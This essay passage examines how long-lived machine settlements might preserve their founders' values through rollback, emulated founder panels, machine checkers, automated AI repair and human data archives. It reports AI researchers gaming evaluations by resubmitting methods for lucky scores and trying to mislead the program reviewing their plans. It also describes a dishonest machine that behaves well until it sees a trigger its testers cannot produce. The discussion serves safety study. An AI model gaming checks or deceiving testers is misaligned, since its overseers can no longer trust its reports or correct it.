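Regular repair is essential. If nobody compares the three copies for 100 periods, each has a 63% chance of corruption and the majority is wrong about 70% of the time, so voting does worse than trusting one copy. The figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a faulty update has a 0.001 chance of corrupting every copy at once, adding copies cannot reduce the risk below 0.001. Forethought recommends keeping copies in widely separated places for this reason, and notes that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for events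 like a meteor strike.

Error correction can make accidental corruption extremely rare with little overhead, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a machine is working properly. For example, a machine that changes its mind after reading a persuasive argument has stored and processed every bit correctly.

### Restoring earlier versions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a whole AI system, and a rollback replaces the current system with that copy. Rollback removes whatever a machine has picked up from experience, including drift that error correction would preserve. In the random-walk model, if machines return to the founders' version every ten years, their spread does not exceed about 0.32 units, however many centuries pass. If they return every century, the limit is 1 unit.

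When the settlement resets a machine, it loses useful experience along with the drift. A controller that had spent thirty years learning how to stop a new blight would have to learn it again while the crops died. Forethought suggests resetting machines often when their tasks need little background. Machines that need long experience would work under supervisors with less of it. These supervisors might misjudge some decisions but could block a catastrophic one. New or very important questions would go to fresh copies of the original system. Each copy would be briefed differently, so that no single account could mislead them all.

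Choosing which version to restore is harder if the machines keep retraining themselves. *Third Eye* (2026) followed 192 candidate updates to language models through another round of self-training, because an update affects both a model's present answers and the data it produces for its next round of training. Assessments of the updates differed before and after that extra round, and the results depended heavily on the model. A version that passes a test now may therefore be a bad one to build on. Testers should also compare every version with the original, not just with the previous one, because if each version may differ from the last by 0.1 units, a hundred approved updates can move the machines 10 units from the founders' values.

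Rollback can't correct a fault in the original. If the habitat's machines began with the welfare score that led them to sedate the bereaved, every restoration would bring back that score, and the machines would sedate the bereaved again. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that repeatedly resetting minds would also raise severe ethical problems if those minds were human, and possibly if they were AI systems whose welfare mattered.

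### What a preserved text leaves open

Perfect storage preserves the words of a rule, but someone still has to apply them. Suppose the settlement's charter gives each person one vote. Eight centuries after the landing, one of the 3,000 residents has her brain scanned and runs 4,000 copies of herself on the settlement's computers. If every copy counts as a person, she wins every election, but if none does, the settlement has taken the vote from thousands of minds that remember being citizens. Even a perfectly preserved charter doesn't settle whether the copies count, because its writers never imagined that one citizen could become thousands.

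The same thing can happen inside a machine. A goal that mentions "people" depends on what the machine takes the word to mean, and that meaning can change as the machine learns. Forethought considers this an especially difficult source of drift. Founders could add explanations and worked examples, but these would cover only problems they had thought of. Forethought gives the example of the Bible, which contains too little detail for anyone to determine what its authors would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology.

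Small errors of interpretation can also accumulate. If each judge starts from the previous ruling and departs from it by a random 0.1 units, the spread after 1,000 rulings is about 3.2 units. If every judge starts from the founders' own explanations instead, the spread stays at 0.1. But returning to the founders each time would produce more conflicting rulings, and residents might reasonably want to know that this year's law will still apply next year.

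### Consulting emulated founders

A stored mind could answer questions that a stored text can't. Whole-brain emulation would mean running a detailed digital copy of a person's brain, which nobody has yet done for a human. Forethought proposes preserving a panel of emulated people or, failing that, of AI systems that have spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When the settlement faced the question about votes, it would start several fresh copies of the panel, give each a different summary of the facts, let them compare their conclusions, and then shut them down. The panel's values would not have drifted over the eight centuries because it would not have been running.

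The panel would still have to catch up on those centuries. Founders who had never met a copied person might need months of conversation with copied people before they could judge fairly, and those conversations could change their values as well as their knowledge. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three signs that something has gone wrong. The better-informed panel might clearly contradict what it originally said. It might reach a conclusion that a less-informed copy, given an accurate summary, would confidently reject for breaking a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or its verdict might depend on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

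These tests would flag manipulation and accident, but the second could also flag moral progress. Someone who despised a group, met its members and dropped the prejudice might well alarm their earlier self. A cautious panel would reject that change, but a less cautious one might accept a clever argument for something terrible.

Whoever prepared the summaries would greatly influence the result. The founders could let panel members question witnesses and examine records themselves, but the members would still be looking at a world that machines had organised. A simulated founder, built by an AI system from diaries and interviews, would be less reliable than an emulation. It might predict the founder's views on familiar subjects very well, but it would have to guess on new ones.

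A panel of emulated founders would be best suited to keeping a settlement close to its founders' values. It might also preserve some understanding of bodily needs, since the founders would remember hunger, whether or not caring about such needs requires a body. It would be a poor guide to what the settlement's current residents want.

### Machines that check other machines

Checkers would be useful for catching faults that nobody had scheduled a panel to consider. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that retrain on their own output after an outside verifier has rejected the bad examples. They first trained an image generator on 500 images from a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining with a verifier, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on the whole collection, but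 they deteriorated badly when it retrained without a verifier.

The verifier also determined where the models ended up. In the mathematical analysis, which uses a simple linear model, retraining eventually draws the model to the centre of what the verifier believes. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. The verifier's position is therefore an anchor in the sense used earlier. On this analogy, a verifier whose values lie 2 units from the founders' would eventually move the machines 2 units away too, even if they had started with exactly the founders' values.

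The analysis applies equally to human and machine verifiers, so it gives people no built-in advantage. A frozen machine has one advantage over people, because its standards don't change.

Machine checkers need to be different from what they check. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models judge their own output unreliably and that mistaken reflection can strengthen a false belief. Three independent checkers that each miss one harmful change in ten would all miss only one in a thousand, but three copies of one model with the same blind spots would all miss one in ten. Founders could use systems that different teams had built from different data, though even those might share mistakes common in human writing.

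A checker also needs to understand what it sees. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that testers are usually at least as capable as the system under test, which would be hard to maintain if the checkers stayed unchanged for centuries while other machines improved. The paper suggests that many fast but weaker systems might together check one that is only slightly stronger. Even then, a dishonest machine could behave well until it saw something that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a particular very large number. Tools that read a machine's internal reasoning might reveal such a plan, but nobody knows how well they would work on future systems. People also miss a great deal when they check machines, so it is fair to compare machine checkers with people's actual record.

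### AI systems that repair AI systems

Finding a fault is of limited use if nobody can correct it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems could correct ten known faults in a small open model, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a score instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, five AI researchers based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it by retraining the model. They read earlier studies, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not train it on a stronger model's answers.

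Three to five public tests measured each fault. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

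The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Variety in the tests mattered, because methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the people never saw their results or got a second attempt, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no difference to their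 results.

A second experiment is closer to what a settlement would need, because the system doing the repairs was slightly weaker than the one it repaired. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired version scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. However, the early version had already received some safety training. The two models were also close in general ability, whereas machines that had improved for centuries might be far more capable than any repairer the founders sent.

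Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the AI researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the detected cheating ended up in the reported results. But the reviewing program and the final check for cheating both used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so the true rate could be higher if the model fails to recognise some of its own tricks.

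The main limit is that all ten faults already had tests. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to problems that are hard to measure, and they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks. They also warn that some faults might appear only in tasks that last days, which would make each experiment slow. A settlement could take thousands of tests with it and repair familiar faults without any people. If machines began harming someone in a way nobody had foreseen, somebody would have to recognise it as harm before the repairs could begin.

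### Stored human judgements

An archive could supply some of that recognition. The founders might send records of millions of human decisions about care, fairness and punishment, along with the reasons people gave, and mix them into every generation's training. Research on model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output, gives some idea of whether this would work.

The early studies used small models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) retrained a language model with 125 million parameters on text from its predecessor, then repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random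 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the decline depends on whether new data replace the old. They trained language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set to train the next, and either discarded the previous stories or kept them all. Errors rose with each round of replacement but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Their analysis of a linear model explains why. Replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so 100 rounds add 100 units. When the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² units, and the total never exceeds about 1.64. If the old data are discarded but each new synthetic set is larger, the total grows slowly without limit, reaching about 5.2 units after 100 rounds.

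Low average error can hide the loss of uncommon features. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a face-generating model trained on accumulated data kept major differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. An archive might similarly preserve the founders' main values while a minority's concerns faded.

Later papers disagree about how much it helps to mix in real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes evidence that the proportion has to be high enough, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for errors that grow without limit, while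 others use it for any lasting loss of quality, so a model could avoid the first and still suffer the second.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, use an equation that shows how both can happen:

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ is the set of proportions in which a model gives its possible answers, and θ₀ is the human proportions. μ is the number of human examples for each machine-made one, and ε is training error. The function τ describes how the model's "temperature" distorts its answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the proportions unchanged, and a lower one makes common answers more common. The term μ(θ₀ − θ) works like the pull in the anchor model.

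Suppose a tenth of the founders held a minority view on a question with two answers, and the machines write at a temperature of 0.5. If training error is negligible and the machines start at the human proportions, the equation gives these results.

| Human examples for each machine-made one | Final share of the minority view |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 9.1% |

With little human data, the minority view doesn't vanish, but it becomes more than ten times rarer than it was among the founders.

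Marchi and colleagues conclude that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. However, their theorem gives a sufficient amount, which may be far more than the minimum. At a temperature of 1, if the rarest answer makes up 1% of human answers, the theorem requires more than 20,000 human examples for each machine-made one. Yet at that temperature the first two terms of the equation cancel, and any steady supply of human data pulls the model towards the human proportions. The remaining error in each proportion is at most the largest training error divided by μ.

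All of this evidence is about what models produce, which is only indirect evidence about their goals. Machines might also settle into a stable pattern unlike human behaviour, as the simple model in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) allows.

### Whether the source has to be alive

Marchi and colleagues define "human data" in a footnote as data from any fixed outside source. A sealed archive fits that description better than living people, because people change. Wang and colleagues prove that an isolated society can't gain information about human standards. This is also a reason to pack a large archive before departure, but not in itself a reason to send people.

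Living people may also be less independent of the machines than an archive is. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a social loop in which people and institutions choose which machine-written material to keep, and that material becomes part of later training data. This can change a community's language even if nobody retrains a model. Residents who had learned to write from machines would partly be returning the machines' style and assumptions to them, while books written before the landing would be free of that influence.

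An archive contains no information about events after the founders sealed it. It couldn't show whether people enjoy living in a new kind of habitat, or whether a new drug eases grief or merely hides it. Archived judgements about older drugs might help, but an account from someone who had taken the new one would be better evidence. A stored source is therefore probably better for staying close to the founders' values, but living people are a much better source for learning what the living want and how new arrangements affect them.

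### Very long stability and preserved mistakes

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a single institution that combines most of these methods. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve complex values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought is most confident that such an institution could store information and, if it already had overwhelming power, defend itself. Forethought is less confident that the institution could keep its machines' motives the same, but still thinks it more likely than not that it could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

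Distance would not necessarily stop machines from preserving the founders' values. If every expedition carried the same stable values, each settlement could keep to them without talking to the others, and they could agree in advance on a procedure for resolving any differences when they met. AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could forbid competitors.

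The argument assumes that people can build AI systems that share an institution's goals, which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges is an unsolved problem. It also requires enough control to stop anyone else from becoming powerful and, in the extreme case, an AI guard for every resident. Such control would answer Hanson's worry about competition, but many founders would consider it worse than drift. Holden Karnofsky used the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years in his "most important century" essays, but he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

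An institution that feared drift could ban philosophical arguments that might change its machines' minds, or stop technological progress altogether. This would make the institution easier to keep stable, but much less able to find out that it was wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* also considers the possibility that careful moral reasoning leads everyone to similar conclusions. If it does, only institutions that refused to do some of that reasoning could preserve whatever values they started with.

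The danger of perfect value storage is that it can preserve mistakes. If respectable Europeans had founded a settlement with it in 1700, the settlement might still have slaves. A panel of emulated founders would see no breach of the charter, the archive would be full of judgements in favour of slavery, and automated researchers would treat any machine that started freeing people as faulty and repair it.

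Random drift would be a bad remedy for flaws in the founders' values. If those values lie 5 units from what the founders would have endorsed on full reflection, a perfect lock leaves the settlement 5 units away forever. Unattended machines that start from the same place are typically about 7.1 units away after 25 centuries, because most directions of drift don't lead towards the better values. The settlement would need a way to correct its values deliberately. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

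People could be one of those sources. The enslaved residents of the 1700 settlement would know something was wrong and would keep saying so in every generation, whatever the archive contained. They would still need a vote or some other power that the machines had to respect. In this role, people would help change the founders' values when those were wrong, which is almost the opposite of holding them in place.

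### Living people and the best substitutes

The substitutes work best against goal drift, where the founders need a fixed original. They work less well against optimization excess, because someone has to notice what the score leaves out. Several different checkers would find more omissions than one, but they might all miss a loss that no designer had thought of.

If no people live in a settlement, nobody there goes hungry when its machines lose embodied concerns, such as caring about hunger. The loss becomes dangerous if the machines later raise children from embryos, receive human visitors or gain power over people elsewhere. Founders who planned any of these would want the machines to keep such concerns for centuries with no people to look after.

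| Failure | What living humans add | What the best substitute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Current evidence of what residents want, but weak protection for the founders' goals, because residents' own values change | Regular restoration of a tested original, with error correction and a sealed archive. This should hold the founders' goals better than people would, if some authority also limits competition |
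| Optimization excess | Complaints about harms that nobody thought to measure, provided the machines have to act on them | Varied AI checkers and automated repair. These can work faster than people on faults that already have tests, but may miss new ones |
| Loss of embodied concerns | People who feel hunger and pain in every generation and can report new kinds of suffering | Medical sensors, records of past suffering and perhaps emulated founders. These could cover known needs, but nobody has tested whether machines would keep caring about them for centuries |
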